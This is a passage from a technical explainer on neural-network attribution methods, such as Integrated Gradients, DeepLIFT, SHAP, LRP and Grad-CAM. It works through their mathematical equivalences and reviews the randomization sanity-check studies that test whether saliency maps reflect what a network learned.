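For DeepLIFT, the input's difference from the baseline replaces the input, and $g$ is the Rescale rule's multiplier, $(h(z) - h(\bar z))/(z - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the nonlinearity's input when the network processes the baseline. This needs little proof because DeepLIFT's multipliers already combine by the chain rule.

The table compares the three factors for some common nonlinearities.

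| Nonlinearity and its input | Slope (Gradient × Input) | $h(z)/z$ (ε-LRP) | Ratio of differences, $\bar z = 0$ (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, $z = 2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh, $z = 2$ | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid, $z = 0.01$ | 0.25 | 50.2 | 0.25 |

For a ReLU, the slope and $h(z)/z$ are both 1 when $z$ is positive and both 0 when it is negative. ε-LRP is therefore equivalent to Gradient × Input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. Sarpong and Commey state this result for networks without biases, but the proof also holds with biases, provided $\epsilon$ is small. The two methods would not match in the earlier example, where $\epsilon = 0.1$ turned relevances of 300 and −299 into about 27 and −27.

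ε-LRP is also equivalent to DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies $h(0) = 0$. An input of zeros then produces zeros in every layer, so every $\bar z$ is zero and DeepLIFT's ratio becomes $h(z)/z$. Tanh meets the condition. The sigmoid doesn't, because it outputs 0.5 at zero.

### What a bias changes

A single ReLU with two inputs is enough to compare the methods. The table gives the attributions to $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ relative to a zero baseline, with and without a bias of −3.

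| Method | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, output 5 | $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 3)$, output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input, ε-LRP | 6, −1 | 6, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, IG | 6, −1 | 2.4, −0.4 |
| Shapley values | 5.5, −0.5 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Occlusion-1 | 5, −1 | 2, −1 |

Without the bias, the ReLU is active all the way from the baseline to the input, so the slopes stay at 2 and −1. More generally, in a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by a positive factor scales every activation by the same factor. No ReLU switches on or off along IG's path, so the gradient is constant there, and Gradient × Input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and IG must all give the same map. The network can still be very nonlinear in other directions, and this affects Shapley values. On its own, $x_2$ sends −1 into the ReLU, which outputs 0. Adding $x_2$ first therefore leaves the output unchanged, while adding it second lowers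 the output by 1, for an average of −0.5.

With the bias, the ReLU switches on only after the input has covered 60 percent of the distance from the baseline. IG averages the slope over the whole distance, which gives 40 percent of the slope's final value. DeepLIFT's ratio gives the same factor, 2/5. Gradient × Input and ε-LRP use the full slope, so their attributions add up to 5 and leave out the bias's contribution of −3. Sarpong and Commey describe the FullGrad method, which also counts these bias terms and brings the total back to 2.

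The difference would not show in a heatmap. The attributions 6 and −1 are exactly 2.5 times 2.4 and −0.4, so all four maps are identical once the software scales the strongest value to full colour. They match only because the network has one ReLU, and so one scaling factor. If the network also adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$, with $x_3 = 4$, Gradient × Input gives 6, −1 and 4, and IG gives 2.4, −0.4 and 4. The most important feature is then $x_1$ under Gradient × Input but $x_3$ under IG.

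Most real networks have biases throughout, so only the equivalence of ε-LRP and Gradient × Input carries over to them exactly. Ancona and colleagues found experimentally that DeepLIFT usually approximates IG well. Sarpong and Commey instead credit them with showing that the two methods coincide in the limit of small changes to the input.

### Linear models

In a linear model, $S_c = \sum_i a_i x_i + b$, the slope for feature $i$ is $a_i$ everywhere, so every method in the table gives $a_i x_i$. A saliency map instead shows $|a_i|$ without multiplying it by the input, which is why the two investments in the earlier example swapped places.

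Ancona and colleagues also argue in the other direction, using a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, their attributions add up to the drop in the score when all $n$ are set to zero. For $n = 1$, this drop is what Occlusion-1 measures. When $n$ is the total number of features, the property is completeness with a zero baseline. They state that their five methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model behaves linearly. According to their proof, any nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal changes the score by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each separately. A method that gives each feature one number can't match both the separate changes and the joint change.

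The proof leaves out nonlinear models whose features don't interact. In $x_1^2 + x_2$, the effect of removing both features is exactly the sum of their separate effects, and IG, Occlusion-1 and Shapley values all give $x_1^2$ and $x_2$. Gradient × Input gives $2x_1^2$ for the first feature, so the five methods still can't all have the property here. But IG, Occlusion-1 and Shapley values agree whenever the features don't interact, even if the model is nonlinear.

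### How the methods divide an interaction

When features do interact, each method needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between them. The function $x_1 x_2^2$ is a pure interaction because it is zero whenever either feature is zero. The table gives the attributions when every feature equals 1, first for this function and then with a separate feature $x_3$ added.

| Method | $x_1 x_2^2$ | $x_1 x_2^2 + x_3$ |
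|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| IG | ⅓, ⅔ | ⅓, ⅔, 1 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½, 1 |
| Occlusion-1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain differences of this kind. They expand the model's output around the baseline as a Taylor series. Each term in the series is a constant times powers of the features' differences from the baseline. Terms with one feature are independent effects, and terms with several are interactions. They prove that fourteen methods all compute weighted sums of these independent effects and interactions, but with different weights.

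IG, Shapley values and Occlusion-1 all give each feature its full independent effect, but they treat interactions differently. IG divides an interaction in proportion to the features' powers, so in $x_1x_2^2$, $x_2$ gets twice as much as $x_1$. The Shapley value divides it equally among the features involved. Occlusion-1 gives the whole interaction to each of them, because removing any one eliminates it. IG and Shapley values therefore agree if the features within each interaction all have the same power.

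Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$. If all three objects are present, the score is 5. The Shapley values are 3⅔ for the book and ⅔ each for the desk and the lamp, and IG would give the same numbers. Occlusion-1 gives 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.

They describe Gradient × Input as treating the model as linear, with the slopes at the input. With a zero baseline, it gives each feature in an interaction the value of the whole interaction times that feature's power. For $x_1 x_2^2$, the powers are 1 and 2, and the attributions are 3 times IG's because the powers sum to 3. A heatmap of $x_1 x_2^2$ alone would therefore look the same with either method. Shapley values and Occlusion-1 would also produce matching heatmaps. Adding $x_3$ as a separate term makes all four methods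 differ, because the term has a different total power and isn't part of the interaction.

Agreement also requires a shared baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the function $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), where IG and the Shapley value both give ½ and ½ with a baseline of (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 0), both give 0 and 1, because only $x_2$ differs from the baseline. Two researchers who apply the same method with these different baselines would disagree more than two who apply IG and SHAP with the same baseline.

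Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should account for nearly all of the output, give none of an interaction's effect to features outside it, and distribute all of each effect. In their analysis, IG, Shapley values and DeepLIFT meet these conditions, so the conditions don't determine whether a split of ⅓ and ⅔ or ½ and ½ is better.

The theory also applies to ReLU networks only indirectly, since a ReLU has a kink where no Taylor series exists. Deng and colleagues suggest considering a smooth approximation instead. They checked their formulas for seven methods on a small sigmoid network that classifies handwritten digits, and the errors were at most 2.69 percent. But they counted only terms up to the second order, and their baseline was the input with random noise added. A black baseline is usually much further from the input, so higher-order terms could matter more.

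### Why so many methods coincide at the last convolutional layer

A network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer is exactly linear as a function of its last feature maps, though far from linear as a function of the pixels. The slope of the class $c$ score at every cell of feature map $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$, where $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects the map to the class and $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. If the activations are treated as the features and the baseline is zero, then Gradient × Input, IG and Shapley values all give each activation $A_{ij}^k$ the value $w_k^c A_{ij}^k / Z$. Summing these values over the feature maps at each position gives the class activation map (CAM) divided by $Z$.

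Selvaraju et al. and Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM (before its ReLU) and HiResCAM give the same sum. Colour scaling removes the factor of $Z$. In such a network, all these maps agree at the last layer because they repeat the same calculation.

*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), a study of programs converted into images, compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer. The researchers found the maps strikingly similar and used only Grad-CAM from then on. In a network that ends in average pooling, the two maps would match on any images, so the match would not be evidence about malware. The researchers expected larger differences at intermediate layers, where the rest of the network is not linear.

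The result doesn't extend to heatmaps that score pixels. IG normally starts from a black image, which isn't the same as setting all the last feature maps to zero because biases can still activate them. SHAP usually hides patches of the image. Both calculations involve all the nonlinear layers below the last feature maps, so this derivation doesn't force a SHAP map of superpixels to resemble Grad-CAM. In the original VGG, the result doesn't hold even at the last convolutional layer because several fully connected layers follow it.

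Grad-CAM++ departs from the shared result because it drops feature maps with negative weights. In this kind of network its formula becomes simple. The second term in the denominator of the pixel weights is exactly $C_k$, the amount that feature map $k$ contributes to the class score. Apart from a factor common to all the maps, the weight of feature map $k$ is therefore

$$\frac{\max(w_k^c, 0)}{2 + C_k}.$$

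If each contribution is small compared with 2, the Grad-CAM++ weight is about half of CAM's weight for the positive maps and zero for the others. This agrees with the earlier finding that Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with positive gradients.

The earlier detectors for ears and wheels have weights of 3 and −2 for "dog". A cell with activations of 4 for ears and 1 for wheels scores 10 under CAM, or 12 if the wheels are left out. A cell with 1 for ears and 4 for wheels scores −5, or 3 without the wheels. Grad-CAM's final ReLU would leave this second cell blank, whereas Grad-CAM++ would colour it faintly as evidence for a dog. The two methods again give nearly the same picture where no feature map with a negative weight is active.

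### Testing the methods on trained networks

When features interact, no method that gives each feature one number can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method they tested comes. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features. For each set, they summed the attributions and measured how much the class score dropped when they set those features to zero. They then computed the correlation between the sum and the drop over the 100 sets, and averaged it over about 1,000 inputs from each dataset. They did this for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80 percent of the features.

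They used four datasets:

- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a fully connected and a convolutional network, each in four versions with different nonlinearities
- CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, with a simple convolutional network
- 1,000 photographs of the ImageNet type, with the much larger Inception V3
- IMDB film reviews labelled as positive or negative, with a shallow fully connected network and with an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order

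All the methods gave equivalent results on the shallow review network, and their correlation with the score was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Training had produced a model in which each word contributed almost independently of the others, even though the network had 250 hidden ReLU units and was not linear by design. It classified 87.3 percent of the test reviews correctly, the same as the LSTM. This is the study's clearest case of agreement with a known cause, and the shared attributions also correctly predict what happens when words are removed.

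IG and DeepLIFT matched closely on most of the other tasks, but not on the LSTM, which multiplies units together in its gates. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a zero baseline, the output is 2. IG attributes 4/3 to $x_1$ and 2/3 to $x_2$, which sum to 2. If DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, as in their formulation, it attributes 2 to each input, because each factor gets credit for the entire product. The total is then 4, twice the output.

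Occlusion-1 had the highest correlation for single features, as its definition guarantees, and its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. In the heatmaps for a handwritten zero, IG gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle, while Occlusion-1 didn't. When the researchers removed pixels in order of attribution, Occlusion-1's choices changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels IG's choices had the larger effect. A single pixel in the middle may hardly matter, but filling in many of them makes the shape less like a zero.

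On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the score. Their maps can therefore have similar speckled patterns without describing the network well.

The measurements have two limitations. Correlation ignores scale, so it would not distinguish the attributions 6 and −1 from 2.4 and −0.4. The meaning of "removed" also depends on how the researchers scaled the data. They set the background to −1 and the strokes to 1, so setting a pixel to zero turned it mid-grey.

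### Attributions as local linear models

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight methods, including gradient methods and SHAP, all approximate the network with a linear model. The methods differ in which altered inputs the linear model has to fit and how they measure the fit. The table below lists seven of them. The eighth, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input and gives the same result as SmoothGrad on average.

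| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| IG | Input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features set to zero | Outputs |
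| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Change in output |

This works for SmoothGrad because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the single gradient that minimises the total squared distance to many others is their average. SmoothGrad is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, and it becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. For IG, the altered inputs are scaled copies of the original, and differentiating with respect to the scaling factors introduces the multiplication by the input. LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only in how much weight they give to each set of features.

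We can predict from the table which methods should give similar attributions. If the network is linear, methods that add noise return its weights, while methods that scale or remove features return the weights times the input. Han and colleagues found the same two groups on nonlinear networks. They explained 100 predictions of a small network that estimates life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, such as its population and health spending. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed one group, and LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, IG and Gradient × Input formed the other.

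They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, to see which method's choices changed the prediction least. The group that includes IG and Kernel SHAP did best when they set these features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. Tests that set features to zero, such as Ancona and colleagues' experiment, therefore favour methods built on doing the same.

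Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If no linear model fits the network everywhere, an explanation that fits well on one set of altered inputs must fit badly on some other set. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation fits worst and draw a line to it from the original. That input may be nothing like the original photograph, so the theorem doesn't show that methods have to disagree about small changes to the photograph.

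Han and colleagues exclude Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ from their framework, arguing that these methods' attributions don't depend on the model. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the last convolutional layer. In a network that ends in average pooling, Grad-CAM before its ReLU is Gradient × Input with the feature maps as the input, and its weights are the network's own. Han and colleagues also exclude LRP and DeepLIFT because their attributions can depend on how the network is wired, but the framework includes Gradient × Input, which is the same as ε-LRP in a ReLU network.

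## How do the image, the architecture and the display make maps look alike?

Heatmaps can also look alike when their formulas have little in common. The methods are applied to the same photograph, usually with the same convolutional network, and software tends to colour the results the same way. The photograph, the network's layout and the display can each produce patterns in a heatmap that are unrelated to what the network learned. Computing heatmaps for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can reveal such patterns.

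### Outlines from the image

Gradient × Input and IG both give a zero score to any pixel that matches the baseline. So if a white digit is on a black background and the baseline is black, both maps show the digit's shape regardless of the gradients.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients. The image's structure dominated the products, especially when most of the image was black. To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that a fifth of the pixels are white (1), the rest are black (0), and the random numbers are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The correlation between the two products is then zero on average, but it rises to about 0.7 if the display drops the minus signs.

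The same thing happens in a linear model with random weights. The gradient map is white noise, while IG gives a noisy copy of the image. (The paper's formula for IG in a linear model contains half of each weight. This is a slip, since the attributions would then add up to only half the change in output.)

### Edges from the convolutions

Convolution can produce outlines even when the gradient is not multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights at the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In an evenly lit area the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant, but it changes near an edge, where the pattern of active ReLUs is different.

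A single row of pixels can show this. The filter below adds a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts three times the pixel. The row continues at the same brightness past both ends.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | −1 | −1 | 3 | −9 | −5 | −5 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
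| Gradient of the total | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is nonzero only around the step from 1 to 5, although nobody trained this filter to find edges. Many other filters with both positive and negative weights behave similarly. If the filter had only positive weights, every ReLU would be active and the gradient would be the same everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that stacked convolutional layers may follow a similar principle, but they don't prove it.

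They also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. For three photographs, the detector's output was strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps for Inception v3, especially those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants. When they multiplied a photograph by the detector's output, the result also looked much like the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

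This resemblance doesn't prove that the heatmaps are wrong, because a network may rely on edges. But many of the edges in a photograph of a bird belong to the bird, so a picture of edges will seem like a sensible explanation of the label "bird" even if it has nothing to do with the network.

### Blobs from coarse maps and central objects

The coarse grid of the last convolutional layer makes maps from Grad-CAM and its relatives look alike, even though they lack fine edges. In ResNet-50, that grid has 7 by 7 cells, so 49 numbers determine the colours of about 50,000 pixels. Blending between neighbouring cells spreads one bright cell over 64 by 64 pixels, or 8 percent of the photograph. If one method highlights the cell over a dog's eye and another highlights the cell next to it, their bright areas will overlap.

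The position of the object also matters. As Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ImageNet photographs tend to show a single object in the centre. A program that highlighted the centre of every photograph, without using a network, would therefore often mark the right object and agree with Grad-CAM.

### Sign and scale lost in the display

Before colouring a map, software often takes the absolute value of each attribution and divides it by the largest absolute value. The table shows the result for two very different sets of attributions.

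| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 10 | −5 | 1 |
| Second map | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| Either map as displayed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Pixel 1 raises the class score in the first map and lowers it in the second, but the two pictures are identical. The pictures also lose the totals of 6 and −0.28, so a reader can no longer check completeness. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge this loss but argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures.

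Some programs also clip the largest values so that a few extreme pixels don't make the rest of the map too faint to see. If the limit is 5, attributions of 5 and 50 get the same colour, so two maps can look the same even if their highest values are at different pixels.

### Testing the methods on random networks

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two randomization tests to find out which methods depend on what the network learned. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the second trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels. If a heatmap stays the same, it can't help find faults in the trained network.

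"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3 with ImageNet, and on a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each tested on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing images). Inception v3 had the right class among its top five guesses for 93.9 percent of test images. The test randomized Inception v3's weights in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layers, and compared the heatmap after each step with the original. A variant randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact.

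They used four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation of the signed attributions, which compares the order of the pixels from most negative to most positive
- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares average brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps

They checked the measures by comparing gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four were close to zero.

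The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods passed the test. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, so those methods failed. Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The map for the trained network looked almost the same as the map for a network with completely random weights.

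In the IG and Gradient × Input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still recognisable after the researchers had randomized many of the layers. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Multiplying by the input explains both results, because it preserves the outline while the random gradients scramble the signs.

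Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM values stayed among the highest, along with those of Guided Backpropagation. This may be because smooth maps with large blank areas resemble one another even when the highlighted regions move.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) reports that a bug in Adebayo's software kept the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when early layers were randomized. In Sixt, Granz and Landgraf's own experiments, the Guided Backpropagation map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation can therefore fail to reflect a randomized layer, but the claim that the maps stay the same no matter how many layers are random is too strong.

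For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained the smaller networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 percent of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those for properly trained networks, and Grad-CAM's became more fragmented. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed too, but for a handwritten zero it still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The digit also stayed visible in the IG and Gradient × Input maps, though the signs of the scores differed. Anyone who saw only these maps could easily have thought they explained a working classifier.

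### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the input

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, conclude that Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet essentially recover part of the input image, which is unrelated to the network's decision. They attribute this recovery mainly to the extra ReLU in the backward pass, which discards negative signals, and to the convolutional filters, each of which covers only a small patch. Their analysis starts with a three-layer network with random weights and extends to max-pooling, deeper networks and a partly trained VGG.

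Random filters can reproduce an image. For example, suppose a patch has two pixels with values (3, 1) and the layer has eight filters: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their opposites. Only the first four give a positive output for this patch, so only their ReLUs are active. These four filters add up to (3, 1), which is the patch itself. The match isn't always exact with so few filters, but a filter is active only if it points roughly towards the patch, so the sum does too.

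In the backward pass, the later layers send a signal to each active filter. If these layers are random, about half of the signals are negative, so the ordinary gradient adds some filters and subtracts others, and on average they cancel. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals and therefore only adds filters, which gives a rough copy of the image patch regardless of the class. Copying is easier with small patches because a few dozen filters can cover the possible directions in a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, while a layer whose filters spanned the whole photograph would need far more.

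### Why some methods lose the class

Sixt and colleagues describe a different problem with the z+ rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The rule passes relevance back through each layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries, so the pixels' relevances come from a product of many such matrices. As the product gets longer, its columns become more alike until they all point in the same direction. A matrix with such columns has rank one, and it turns every input into a multiple of the same column.

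Suppose that a network has three layers with two units each, and that the z+ rule gives these matrices, with the one nearest the image on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.5 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.520 & 0.496 \\ 0.480 & 0.504 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each column adds up to 1 because the rule conserves relevance. If the explanation for "cat" starts with a relevance of 10 on the first unit and the explanation for "dog" starts with 10 on the second, the two input pixels get these amounts:

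| Layers passed through | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| The left matrix only | 7, 3 | 4, 6 |
| The left two matrices | 5.8, 4.2 | 4.6, 5.4 |
| All three | 5.2, 4.8 | 4.96, 5.04 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost the same. With more layers, the class could change only the total relevance, and colour scaling removes that difference. Negative matrix entries can prevent this convergence. For example, the matrix with columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also conserves relevance, but its square has columns (5, −4) and (−4, 5), which are further apart.

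Sixt and colleagues prove the convergence for infinitely long products of non-negative matrices, provided the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. In simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the researchers also measured it directly. They started the backward pass from random relevances in 1,000 cases, based on 200 images, and compared the directions of the results using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For the z+ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers.

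In VGG-16, the z+ rule's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical. The SSIM between maps for the correct class and maps for a randomly chosen class was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| z+ rule, deep Taylor decomposition | Converges, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP with separate positive and negative terms | Converges at the usual settings |
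| Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet | Insensitive to later layers, but not covered by the theorem |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge, because positive and negative terms affect each other |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, IG, Gradient × Input, epsilon rule | Do not converge |
| Grad-CAM, SHAP, occlusion | Do not converge, because they do not use such a chain |

Here, SHAP means the versions that run the model without using its internals. Sixt and colleagues tested the explanation for DeepLIFT by changing the method to keep positive and negative terms separate, and the modified version converged too.

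Mixing LRP rules, as the study of tissue images did, solves only part of the problem. With the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers of VGG-16, changing the class could make whole areas of the map brighter or darker, but the fine details stayed the same. ResNet-50 showed little of even this regional effect because the filters in its late layers cover much of the 7 by 7 grid.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed because standard photographs usually contain only one object. They also point out that these methods tend to highlight contours, although other research has found that convolutional networks often depend more on texture. For example, a network can classify a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat's fur is replaced with elephant skin. A map with a neat outline may therefore look convincing without showing what the network used.

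*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends Guided Backpropagation, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, which it groups together because they filter out negative signals. It argues that these methods trace the input through the weights of active neurons, so their maps show which input information the model uses. The maps could therefore help show what gets through the network, but if the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same, they can't show why the network chose one over the other.

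### Does the choice of images decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they argue that the original tests can't show whether it does. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so even a random network responds mainly to it. A good explanation of the trained network would also highlight the digit. The maps for the two networks may therefore match even when the method works properly.

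They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different features from those a random network responds to. In the first, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided Backpropagation's maps for ordinary digits now differed clearly from those for a random network. In the second, they added a rectangle or a ring to some of the digits and trained one network to recognise the shapes and another to recognise the digits. Both networks were 99 percent accurate, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network had been trained to recognise.

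The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The label always came from the same group of five classes, so the network could ignore the other photograph. The trained network was about 77 percent accurate. Guided Backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network and for one without the extra training. The plain gradient gave similar results.

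These experiments show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, although Yona and Greenfeld rely on visual comparison and show only a few examples. They don't contradict the finding by Sixt and colleagues that the affected methods give almost the same map for the correct class and a random one. A network trained on the pairs could stop responding to baboons in its middle layers, whereas a network that recognises both cats and dogs needs features for both. Chaszczewicz (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* A failed test may show only that, for that method and task, the network's architecture is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It doesn't prove that the method always ignores the weights.

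Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that scores on the weight test depended more on the network than on the attribution method. They tested networks that find and label several objects in a photograph, and scored the changes by eye for 15 images. All four attribution methods got 7 points with EfficientDet-D0, while Guided Backpropagation got 1 point with Faster R-CNN. One reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and gives the ordinary gradient.

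### Do the tests reward noise?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the weight test measures change. Several of them helped develop LRP, some versions of which do badly in the test. They blurred the highest-scoring patches of a photograph and measured how far the network's output dropped. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better by this measure than the gradient, Gradient × Input and IG, although the weight test had ranked Guided Backpropagation below all three.

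They trace part of the discrepancy to SSIM, which multiplies two factors for each pair of patches $A$ and $B$. One factor compares the patches' average values. The other compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance within a patch, and $c$ is a small constant. If the patches contain unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the SSIM. A method that produced a new random picture every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. The gradient also has an unfair advantage because much of its map looks like noise. SSIM can also be too high. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a checkerboard pattern in Faster R-CNN's maps kept the SSIM high even though the pattern had moved.

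The second objection is that when randomization starts from the top, the layers below still detect faces and fish, and their strongest activations tend to dominate the input to the random layers. Suppose a random unit receives equally many strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are five times as large. If the strong ones together make a positive contribution, the chance that the weak ones contribute more is only about 6 percent. Binder and colleagues randomized everything above the 12th layer of VGG-16, and the LRP maps still highlighted facial features and the outline of a fish, but not a lake or grass. A correct explanation of this partly random network should perhaps highlight the same features.

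Residual networks make this problem worse because their shortcuts carry activations past the randomized layer. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer were clearly correlated. If the network has hardly changed, its heatmap shouldn't change much either.

Binder and colleagues also report a reply by Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the designers of IG, who showed that IG passes the weight test when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. This is consistent with the drop in signed rank correlation that Adebayo's team had found. The test result for IG therefore applies more to the unsigned map than to the signed attributions.

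These objections make it hard to rank methods with the weight test, but they don't explain every failure. Sixt and colleagues found that maps for different classes were almost identical even in trained networks, which had no random layers. Their cosine measure doesn't use SSIM either. The better results with blurred patches are compatible with this, because a map that outlines the object for every class can do well in such a test if the photograph contains only one object. Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should respond to a change in the weights, and recommend using the test only to check whether a map changes at all.

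### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the weight test. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. It also randomizes the network from the first layer upwards, so that no learned features from the early layers reach the later ones. With less noise in the maps, the gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise explains some of the original difference between the methods, but most of it remains.

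Averaging also means that the test evaluates a smoother map. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be appropriate if people will see the speckled original.

Efficient MPRT compares the entropy of two maps rather than their individual pixels. It sorts each map's attributions into a histogram and calculates the entropy, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative increase in entropy after the entire network is randomized. The test needs only two maps per image, and it ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. But a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomization moved a red patch from a dog's face to the sky without changing its values, the score would be zero, even though the explanation would be completely different.

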